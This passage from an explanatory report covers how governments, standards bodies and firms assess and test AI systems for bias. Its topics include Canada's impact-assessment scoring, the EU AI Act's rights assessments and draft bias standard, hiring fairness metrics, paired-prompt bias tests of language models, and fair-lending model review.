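Staff training also increases with the level, from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, where the department must verify that staff have completed them. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, test for bias, monitor results and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

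The deduction can move a system to a lower level. A system with 92 risk points scores 54% and falls in Level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 safeguard points, the risk score falls to about 78, or 46%, and the system moves to Level II. A human no longer has to make the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system. The department answers all the questions itself, so an optimistic description of its safeguards could remove two of the stronger checks.

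The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. On the risk questions, a team that knows little about its system may therefore get a lower rating than a team that has investigated its system and found problems.

Departments complete the form at the start of design and again before the system goes into operation, to confirm that the answers describe what they built. The second assessment lets reviewers notice if a tool meant to sort files now recommends refusals. Departments must also update the form on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

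### The assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment, which is not scored, before they first use a high-risk system in one of the sensitive areas the Act lists. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, except when the system is used in critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

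Most private employers are therefore exempt. If a city council and a supermarket both bought the hiring software from the earlier example, only the council would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

The text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* requires the deployer to describe:

- the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
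- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

The council may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider, but must update anything that has changed. It may also refer to the relevant parts of its data-protection assessment instead of repeating them. It then notifies the national authority that supervises AI products of the results. Article 27 does not require the council to wait for permission, and it sets no level of risk at which the council must abandon the project.

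Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms that Article 27, like the Act's other duties on these systems, applies only from December 2027. Systems already on the market by then must meet the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later, according to Orrick, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

The EU's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire for deployers to fill in. It had not done so when the preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* appeared, at which point the deadline was still August 2026. The preprint adds that the Act's preamble suggests involving the people concerned, though the article's list of contents omits this. Public bodies that want to start early can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil-society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which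 divides the work into five phases.

### How well organisations carry out these assessments

Canada has the longest record, but its departments were slow to start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed newspaper findings that departments had filed only one assessment, by the Treasury Board itself, and that the defence department had failed to do one. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the number had reached 22 by August 2024. Nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department.

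The federal register that the government released in November 2025 lists far more AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 across 42 departments and agencies. The two figures do not give a compliance rate, because many of the registered systems need no assessment. Departments use 86% of the 409 internally, and the directive covers only systems that contribute to administrative decisions.

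Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the process, told Kaye that the assessments also varied in quality, though they had improved. IT departments wrote many of the early ones, and he suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights might not be equipped for the task. Departments do not have to work with his team, though he thought the results were better when they did.

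*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises the form itself. In a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews, it finds little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. Some questions, including whether the stakes were very high, allowed only a yes or no answer. The government's June 2025 revision partly addresses this criticism by adding more detailed questions and more space for explanations.

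Space for a longer answer does not guarantee a useful one. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorts a backlog of employment-insurance cases includes a question about how the department will confine the system to the need it has identified. The reply opens by stressing adherence to the Treasury Board's guidelines. A reviewer would learn more from a list of the decisions for which staff may not use the model.

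It is harder to find out whether assessments change or stop projects. Kaye gives no example of a cancelled project. Departments do not have to publish an assessment until a system is about to go into operation. If managers drop a project after a bad assessment, there may be no public record of it, so the published assessments cannot show how often this happens.

Kaye describes how outsiders benefited when the immigration department published an analysis by gender, age and other characteristics alongside its assessment of a tool for sorting work-permit applications. Immigration lawyers learned from it that country of origin, travel history and medical requests affected how the tool categorised applicants. Country of origin can stand in for ethnicity, so this gave them a specific point to question. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*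 (2024) proposed asking departments directly whether any inputs could be proxies for protected characteristics.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. According to Riehle (2026), in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, the agency based its report on interviews with developers, vendors and users in fields including employment, education and policing. After piloting its own rights assessment for algorithms, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended that public bodies share their work, since several municipalities may use the same algorithm. It also wanted clearer guidance on how the assessment relates to others that public bodies already carry out.

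Late assessment is an old problem. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on all kinds of impact assessment, cites several studies in which officials did the assessment after making the main policy decisions. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, ask what organisations do with the findings. They were involved in a community-based assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, California, and a front-page newspaper story about the pilot appeared before the assessment was finished.

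### What a buyer has to ask

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (August 2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered how far a public body that buys a system may rely on its supplier's assurances about bias. The force had been trialling cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a list of wanted people. Edward Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, argued among other things that the force had not properly considered whether the software was less accurate for women and ethnic minorities.

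English law requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In a case about a police force's use of software, the supplier told the court that its training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but it would not release the details, which it considered commercially confidential. The judges could understand the supplier's position, but held that the police could not delegate their duty and that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

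The court rejected the force's two other arguments. The first was that officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court said that people make mistakes too and that the checks did not discharge the duty. The second was that an officer had analysed the alerts by sex and ethnicity. However, the system deleted the images of everyone who did not trigger an alert, so the force did not know how many women or members of each ethnic group had walked past. Without those totals, it could not calculate a false-positive rate for any group.

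The force lost on this point because it had not made reasonable enquiries into whether the software was biased, and running only a trial did not excuse this. The judges did not find that the software was biased. Bridges also won on two other grounds, one of them that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras.

For the employer in the earlier example, the questions to put to the software company would be:

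- What does the model predict, and whose past decisions or ratings did it learn from?
- How many people from each group were in the training and test data?
- What are the selection and error rates for each group at the pass mark we intend to use?
- Can we, or a tester we appoint, run the software on our own applicants?
- Will you tell us before an update changes the results?

A supplier may refuse to answer some of these questions, so the buyer should settle them in the contract while it can still choose another supplier. Under Canada's directive, when a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it where an audit, investigation or court case requires this, and the right to let outsiders examine it. A small employer has less bargaining power than a national government, but it can still decline to buy if the supplier will not provide results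 by group or allow a test.

### Language models with no single purpose

The same large language model can write a poem, summarise a medical file or rank job applicants, so its developer cannot state one intended purpose and test against it. Developers set general limits and leave the specific purpose to the organisation that uses the model. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit and housing without human review. An employer that wants to rank applicants with a general-purpose model has to write its own statement of purpose and carry out its own review.

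Public rules can likewise apply according to how a system is used. Canada's directive covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the directive may also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

Developers also publish behaviour specifications, which describe how they want their models to act. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic replaced the constitution for its Claude models with a much longer version in January 2026. Both companies use these documents in training.

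The specifications deal with two kinds of fairness, one of which is fair treatment of different groups of people. In its 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to discriminate on personal characteristics or group membership when making decisions, unless the law or the context requires it, and to apply the same reasoning to different groups. Anthropic lists equal and fair treatment among the values Claude should weigh. It also says Claude should refuse to help a business discriminate illegally against its users, even if the business instructs it to. A job applicant whose CV an employer gives to Claude is not a user, so the applicant depends on the more general instructions about fairness and harm to others.

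The other kind is even-handedness between opinions. OpenAI wants its models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant positions on a contested question fairly. Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, and asks it by default to use neutral terms and not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Both companies also warn against false balance where the evidence clearly favours one side. Customers can change some of these defaults, for example to build a debate practice tool that argues one side.

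A model could be even-handed about immigration policy and still rate applicants with foreign names lower. Neither company's specification includes a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups, so the employer could not use the rule against discrimination to decide whether to accept selection rates of 52% and 31%. People could also disagree about how to apply OpenAI's exception for context.

The companies themselves make the final decision on what goes into these documents. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge model responses, compared their views with the Model Spec and adopted some of the changes this suggested. Anthropic sought comments on its constitution from outside experts and from its own models. A customer or member of the public who objects to a rule on fairness has no formal right of appeal.

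A published specification helps a reviewer settle some complaints. If a model refuses to present one party's arguments, the reviewer can tell whether the developer intended this or training failed. But the document only describes how the developer intends the model to behave. OpenAI has acknowledged that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic that its training methods are imperfect and Claude may not fit the constitution in every respect. An outsider also cannot tell from the document what instructions a particular business has added, or whether the model treats two equally qualified applicants alike. An employer therefore has to test the model on the task it has in mind, with the instructions it plans to use.

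## How fairness tests are set, run and reported to reviewers

The people who test the hiring software should decide what counts as a failure before they see any results. If they wait, they can run a dozen metrics and report the one that makes the software look best, or set the limit just above the gap they found.

### The order of work

The testers first name the groups at risk. Discrimination law provides a starting list, but the testers may need to add combinations, such as older women. For each risk, they choose a metric and write down their reasons. If the company worries most that qualified applicants from group B will miss an interview, it might compare true-positive rates. After that, a manager with authority over the product sets the tolerance, the largest gap the company will accept, and decides what happens if the software exceeds it.

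Testing starts only after that. The team first checks how many people from each group the data contains, whether one group has more missing entries, and how reliably it records who was qualified. The team then runs the software on applicants whose records it kept out of training and compares the groups' results at the pass mark the employer will use. It sends the results to a person or group that can delay or stop the release, such as the review board.

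| Step | What software can do | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Name the groups at risk | Count the people in each group | Which groups and combinations to test |
| Choose a metric | Calculate dozens of them | Which mistake matters most, and why |
| Fix the tolerance | Estimate the smallest gap the sample could reveal | How large a gap is acceptable |
| Test the data | Find missing entries, uneven labels and possible proxies | Whether past decisions are good evidence |
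| Test the outputs | Compare rates and calculate the uncertainty | Whether the test applicants resemble the real ones |
| Report | Produce tables and charts | Whether to release, restrict, repair or stop the system |

A useful report gives the number of people behind each percentage, results on metrics the team did not choose, and the groups the team could not test. Many reviewers probably receive less. At first, some of the practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed confused fairness with accuracy. A board that receives only an overall accuracy figure cannot tell whether the errors fall mainly on one group.

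### The adverse impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The best-known measure for hiring is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group.

The software passes 52% of group A and 31% of group B, so the ratio of B's pass rate to A's is 0.31 ÷ 0.52 = 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The agencies intended it as a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to examine more closely. An employer can still defend a selection method with a ratio of 0.60 as necessary for the job, and can lose a case even if the ratio is 0.85.

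The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If an employer passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, which looks harmless, but people in the second group are five times as likely to be rejected (10% against 2%).

A low ratio may be due to chance, especially when few people apply. A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if both groups had the same underlying pass rate. If 52 of 100 applicants from group A pass and 31 of 100 from group B, that figure is about three times in 1,000, so chance is a poor explanation. If only ten people had applied from each group and the software had passed five from A and three from B, the ratio would still be 0.60, but chance would produce a gap of two or more people about half the time. One more pass for B would raise the ratio to 0.80.

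The rule can miss real gaps when groups are large. If 10,000 people apply from each group and the software passes 50% of A and 41% of B, the ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the rule. Yet 900 fewer people from B get an interview, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Statistical significance is not enough by itself, because in groups of this size even a gap between 52% and 50% is significant. A manager has to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter.

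Ferrara and his co-authors found both kinds of error when they tested fixed thresholds on subgroups defined by several characteristics at once, such as race, sex and age. Their alternative uses a standard large-sample test for big groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. It also gives the smallest gap that a test could detect in a group of a given size. If a company has only a few older women from an ethnic minority in its test data, the result for them may fall in what Ferrara calls a "no-power zone", where the data cannot show unfairness even if it exists. The report should then describe the result as unknown, because a reviewer could mistake "no significant difference" for a pass.

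A gap that chance cannot explain may still have a cause related to the job. Ferrara's thesis includes a method for testing rankings whose formula the tester cannot see. It removes the parts of the ranking and of group membership that job-related information can predict, then measures whether the two remainders are still associated. The result depends on what the tester counts as job-related. If that includes gaps in employment, for example, the method will treat a disadvantage to women who took time off to raise children as explained.

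### The standardised mean difference

To calculate an adverse impact ratio, testers need to know who passed. When a system produces a score and nobody has yet chosen a pass mark, they can compare the groups' average scores instead:

standardised mean difference = (mean score of A − mean score of B) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between people, and dividing by it lets reviewers compare systems that use different scales. Some testers use the average standard deviation within the groups and others use the standard deviation across all applicants, so testers should report which they used.

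Suppose the hiring software gives A an average of 62 points and B an average of 54, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group. The standardised mean difference is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4. Psychologists conventionally regard 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but those labels don't measure fairness in hiring. The effect of this difference on the adverse impact ratio depends on the pass mark. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, the ratio is 0.88 at a pass mark of 40, 0.71 at 60 and 0.53 at 80. The ratio could therefore fall below four-fifths when an employer raises the pass mark because more people have applied, even if the software hasn't changed. Testers should report the ratio at every pass mark the employer is likely to use.

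### What fairness toolkits do

Free software can perform most of these calculations. Two of the best-known toolkits are Fairlearn, which Microsoft started and a wider group of volunteers now maintains, and AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018. Both calculate metrics for each group and include methods for reducing gaps before, during or after training.

Before training, a team can adjust the data with a method such as reweighing, which AI Fairness 360 offers. Reweighing gives each person a weight so that group membership and the recorded outcome are no longer related. The weight is the number of people the tester would expect with that combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the running example, 90 of the 200 applicants are qualified, so the tester would expect 45 from each group. The 30 qualified people from B each get a weight of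 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5, and the 60 from A each get 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Reweighing makes sense if past raters underrated B, but if the ratings were right, the model learns from data that misrepresents the applicants.

A team can make fairness part of what a model optimises during training. One of Fairlearn's methods retrains a model repeatedly, giving more weight to the cases that push the gap between groups over a chosen limit, until the gap falls within that limit. AI Fairness 360 can train a second model to infer people's group from the first model's predictions, while training the first to make this harder.

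Both toolkits can adjust a trained model's decisions without changing the model. Fairlearn can set a separate pass mark for each group, but this requires knowing every applicant's group at the time of the decision. Fairlearn cannot check whether the law on disparate treatment allows this.

Studies of the people who use these tools have found problems with both the tools and their use. In 2021 Lee and Singh compared six toolkits, consulted practitioners through a focus group, interviews and a survey, and found several gaps between what the toolkits offered and what people in industry needed. In an earlier study, cited by Boufaied and colleagues, Holstein and colleagues conducted interviews and surveyed 267 practitioners. They found that researchers had concentrated on removing bias from algorithms, while practitioners wanted more help with collecting data and with auditing systems when they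 had little information about people's characteristics.

In a 2023 study, Balayn and colleagues gave 30 practitioners a model to develop and asked them about their choices. The researchers concluded that fairness toolkits could help people consider fairness, but could also encourage a checkbox approach that neglected harms the built-in metrics didn't measure. Because this was an exercise, the findings may not reflect how the same people work under commercial pressure.

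Some fairness metrics are misused because of their names. AI Fairness 360 labels its ratio of selection rates "disparate impact", although in law a low ratio is only the first step in a disparate impact case. Watkins, McKenna and Chen argued in 2022 that researchers and toolmakers had wrongly turned the four-fifths rule into a definition of disparate impact. A developer who relies on the label may tell the review board that software with a ratio of 0.81 is lawful, but no toolkit can establish that.

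### The draft European standard on bias

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. The article does not specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. European standards bodies are writing a standard, prEN 18283, to explain how providers can meet these requirements.

Napolitano (2026) describes the current draft in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*. A provider would have to identify the groups at risk, starting with the grounds in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The provider would then choose and justify a metric for each risk, set its tolerances before testing, and record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical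 documentation. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot do equally well on every metric.

The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's outputs, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. For the hiring software, the company would have to compare which applicants the software passes, but could choose not to find out which of them employers then interview and hire.

The provider must also show that the system is acceptable, instead of presuming so until a test reveals a problem. This matters most when samples are small. Suppose the company sets a tolerance of five percentage points for the gap in true-positive rates. The software passes 48 of the 60 qualified applicants from group A and 24 of the 30 from group B. Both rates are 80%, so the measured gap is zero, but the 95% margin of error is about 18 points in either direction. An ordinary significance test would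 find no significant difference, and the software would pass. If the company had to show that the true gap was below five points, the same data would not be enough. Even with a measured gap of zero, it would need about 500 qualified applicants from each group.

Critics of the standard object that companies still choose what is fair. Napolitano points out that a provider decides on the metric and the tolerance, usually assesses its own system, and shares the bias profile only with the authorities. A rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which gap the provider considered acceptable. The draft's scope gives this objection some support. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body, the draft covers bias that the provider and deployer regard as unwanted, judged against what they have specified for the system.

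Napolitano's example is a dispute about job adverts on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, women received 93% of the showings of an advert for preschool teachers but 6% of those for a mechanic's job, although neither advert targeted men or women. The French equalities regulator ruled in October 2025 that the system discriminated. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the ruling and argued that its algorithms are meant to show adverts to the people most interested in them. A company that defines success this way may see no fault in the figures. The case also shows why the recommended test of real outcomes matters, because an employer who tests for bias only among its applicants will learn nothing about women who never saw the mechanic's job.

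In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) criticise the lawmakers, arguing that Article 10 leaves difficult questions of value to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer the questions themselves, and if they seek agreement among companies, unions and campaigners, they may never reach it. The resulting standard could be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers. Davis and Schmidt wrote before the current draft, which largely avoids being too rigid by leaving metrics and tolerances to the provider, but this opens it to Napolitano's criticism.

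Still, a written tolerance would improve on the vague requirements reviewers often face now. A company could choose a generous limit, but it would have to justify that choice and could not quietly raise the limit after a bad result. An authority that disagreed would have a specific number to challenge. Following the standard would not excuse discrimination that other laws forbid.

As of early December 2026, prEN 18283 is still a draft, and following it gives a provider no presumption of compliance. The standards bodies opened it for public comment in October, and DIN dates its edition November 2026. After the comment period, a working group has to deal with the objections. The process may then move quickly. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that key AI standards could go straight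 to publication after a positive vote in the public enquiry, without the usual formal vote. The Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal to give it legal effect.

Outsiders find it hard to follow how the drafters of the EU's AI standards reach their decisions. The Commission told a complainant that it could not share the responsible committee's minutes widely with the public because of data protection and copyright. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in November 2026. The Ombudsman had earlier asked the Commission whether it would write its own specifications if the standards proved deficient.

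### Testing without group data

These tests work only if the testers know, or can estimate, who belongs to which group. Many organisations never ask applicants about their ethnicity or disability, and some applicants prefer not to answer when asked. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, so a test that uses only their data can give the wrong result for everyone else.

American lenders face an additional problem because the law generally stops them from asking about race outside mortgage lending. Regulators and lenders have therefore estimated it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines a person's surname and address with census data:

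probability of a race, given surname and area ∝ share of people with that surname who are of that race × share of people of that race who live in that area.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the tester scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.5 × 4) ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 80%. The calculation assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to where people live.

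The estimate is often wrong for individuals. Some testers count a person as Black only if the probability is at least 80%. In 2014 a consultancy working for an association of lenders applied this cut-off to mortgage records, which contain borrowers' stated race, and found that it correctly identified fewer than a quarter of the Black borrowers. The association wanted to discredit the method, but a cut-off does tend to miss Black people with common surnames who live in mixed neighbourhoods.

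Those errors can distort the measured gap as well as the count. In a 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues explained why a cut-off can exaggerate or understate a disparity. The people it identifies as Black tend to live in more segregated areas, and if lenders approve fewer loans there, the gap will look too large. An alternative is to count the applicant above as 0.8 of a Black person and 0.2 of a white person. But this method mixes together the results of Black and white applicants who have the same surname and address, so it understates the gap if a lender treats them differently.

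BISG may be accurate enough for a reviewer to identify a large portfolio that needs investigation. It is much less suitable for small samples or decisions about individuals, and it cannot be used to test for bias by disability or religion. It also needs census data on race by surname and area, which many European countries do not have.

### Using sensitive data under EU law

European data-protection law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data and restricts their use, even for testing. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can usually test for gaps between men and women more easily than for gaps between ethnic groups.

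The AI Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems a limited right to use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved this right to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It did so because, according to its preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, bias can also come from deployers' actions and from systems outside the high-risk list, such as some tools that assess applications for public permits. In the running example, both the employer and the software company can now rely on Article 4a.

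The article's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, sets strict conditions. The organisation must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit reuse of the data and protect it with strong security measures, including pseudonymisation;
- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
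- record why it needed the data.

The ban on sharing could complicate testing of the hiring software. The employer may know its applicants' ethnicity, but it could not simply send those records to the software company, which has the model and the engineers. The employer would probably have to run the test itself, following the company's instructions. Deletion also makes it harder to repeat a test on the same people after the software is updated.

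In January 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities supported the amendment's aim of making the Act workable but, according to Mondaq, raised concerns about the wider use of sensitive data and insisted that protection of fundamental rights must not be weakened. The Commission had proposed allowing the processing of such data where it was "necessary". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and the European Parliament raised this standard to "strictly necessary".

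The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) accepts that organisations must identify and correct bias, but objects that the proposal made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. This is a fair criticism of the wider permission, which expressly creates no obligation to test. People with disabilities bear the risk of a leak whether or not the organisation corrects the bias it finds. But without using data on disability, an organisation often cannot show that its software disadvantages disabled applicants.

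### Paired prompts for language models

Because a language model can give a different answer each time and may produce prose instead of a score, testers often use paired prompts. They give the model the same CV twice, changing only a detail that suggests a person's group, such as the name, and repeat this with many names, jobs and wordings. Testers don't need to know who was qualified, as they would to compare true-positive rates, because both CVs list the same qualifications.

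In a 2024 study, Wilson and Caliskan of the University of Washington used language models to match CVs with job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of their tests, and names associated with women in only 11%. Other studies have found bias in the opposite direction. In 2023 Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan. In some settings the model favoured women and non-white people but disadvantaged older people. Adding instructions not to discriminate reduced the differences.

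Simple anti-bias instructions may fail in practice. In 2025 Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to a hiring task, including a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the instructions had worked in a plainer test. All three studies used models that companies have since replaced, so their figures do not describe current models. But the studies' results differ, which is a good reason for an employer to test its own model with its own instructions.

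Paired prompts mainly detect disparate treatment. A model that gives the same rating to two CVs that differ only in name may still mark down a writing style or type of career that is more common in one group. To find this disparate impact, the employer has to run the model on a realistic set of applicants and calculate a standard measure such as the adverse impact ratio.

AI companies also use paired prompts to test political even-handedness. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked for similar help from opposing political positions, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. Another model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model had refused. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini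 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, with about 500 prompts, some neutral and some politically charged, on 100 topics. OpenAI checked the responses for five problems, including personal political opinions, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. It reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. Strongly worded liberal prompts affected objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones.

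Reviewers cannot compare the two companies' scores directly because the companies measured different things. Each company also chose its own topics and used AI models as judges, which may share the biases they are supposed to find. Anthropic partly addressed this by repeating the grading with other models and publishing its materials so that outsiders could rerun the test. Whoever runs the test still has to decide when two answers should be alike, because a model that correctly rejects a false claim from one party and accepts a true one from the other may look uneven in a paired test.

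### The US rule on buying unbiased AI

The US government has made political neutrality a condition of some federal contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

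The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documents from suppliers, such as an acceptable-use policy and information about the model, along with a way for users to report bad answers. They can also ask for the results of bias tests. Under the order, a supplier that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for removing its system. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

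Supporters of the rule can point to real failures such as Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced racially diverse images of historical figures, including America's founders, without being asked to. Google apologised and suspended the feature. A public agency has good reason to want accurate answers and to know about instructions that might slant them. The rule covers only what the government buys, so companies can still sell other models elsewhere. It also lets suppliers comply partly through disclosure, which is easier to check than neutrality.

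Opponents say the order takes a side while demanding neutrality, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has argued that the government is using its purchasing power to impose its views, and that companies may abandon work to reduce bias and produce less accurate models as a result. The concern is strongest where the same change could be seen as correcting a model or distorting it. For example, if a developer adjusts a model that depicts nearly all chief executives as men, officials may disagree about whether the change removes a stereotype or manipulates the facts.

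Disclosure avoids some of this argument, because officials can read a supplier's instructions without agreeing on what neutrality means. It is less useful for judging whether the model is neutral, since slanted answers can also come from training data that nobody chose for political reasons. Paired prompts can reveal some of those slants, but the budget office set no passing score, so each agency must decide how much slant it will accept.

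## What lenders do when a model fails a fairness test

American lenders have dealt with failed fairness tests for longer than most other users of predictive models. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids it in any kind of lending. Banks have used statistical models for most of the years since, so they have often had to decide what to do when a model predicts repayment well but approves fewer people from one group.

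*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how lenders decide what to do when a model fails. The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and interviewed 35 from dozens of organisations: 11 engineers, seven lawyers, seven regulators and ten people from outside firms, such as vendors. Some had worked in more than one of these roles. The interviews covered how lenders test models, who sees the results and who decides how to respond.

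The sample includes nobody from small lenders or state regulators. The researchers relied on what people told them, and compliance staff have reasons to leave out failures that could cause legal trouble. The researchers did not measure whether lenders' gaps became smaller. The interviews describe practice just before the Trump administration began to dismantle much of federal fair-lending enforcement.

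### From risk rating to disparate-impact test

Every interviewee who worked for a lender covered by these laws described a unit responsible for fair lending. Suppose a bank has built a model that predicts whether personal loan applicants will repay, and plans to use it to decide whom to approve. The fair-lending unit starts by rating the model's risk, which depends largely on how directly the model affects customers. A model that approves or prices loans gets the most thorough review, while one that forecasts how many staff a call centre needs might get almost none.

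Reviewers then check the model's inputs to prevent disparate treatment. They remove protected characteristics, ask whether each remaining input is intuitively connected to creditworthiness, and calculate whether any input is correlated closely enough with a protected characteristic to act as a proxy. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs. Builders cannot use red inputs, yellow inputs need more analysis, and green inputs have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. For the personal-loan model, race would be red, postcode might be yellow, and missed payments would probably be green.

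Several green inputs on the lists may together reveal a person's group, and a single green input, such as credit history, can produce a large gap between groups. Lenders therefore also test their highest-risk models for disparate impact, usually with the adverse impact ratio or the standardised mean difference. Where they don't know applicants' race, they use BISG to estimate it.

Each lender decides how large a gap has to be before it investigates further. One lender used a different test, which compared the model's predictions with the past default rates of Black and white borrowers. It considered the model low-risk if the predictions did not widen the historical difference. This test can show that the predictions match the record, but not whether another model would predict repayment equally well and approve more Black applicants. The historical rates may also partly reflect the terms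 of those borrowers' loans.

### The search for a less discriminatory algorithm

If the personal-loan model fails, the fair-lending unit looks for a less discriminatory algorithm, an alternative that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups. The idea comes from disparate-impact cases. Even if the lender shows that a practice serves a legitimate business need, the person suing can win by pointing to another practice that would meet the need equally well and do less harm. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), several federal and state regulators had by then told firms to look for such alternatives while developing their models.

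Alternatives usually exist because models with the same overall accuracy can be wrong about different people. Suppose two models each wrongly reject 20 applicants who would have repaid. With one model, 14 of the 20 might be from group B, and with the other only 10. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) explains that such alternatives exist whenever a model is less accurate than the best one the data would allow. It concludes that a company that makes some effort can almost certainly find a model with a smaller gap between groups than its first one, though it will struggle to find the model with the smallest gap.

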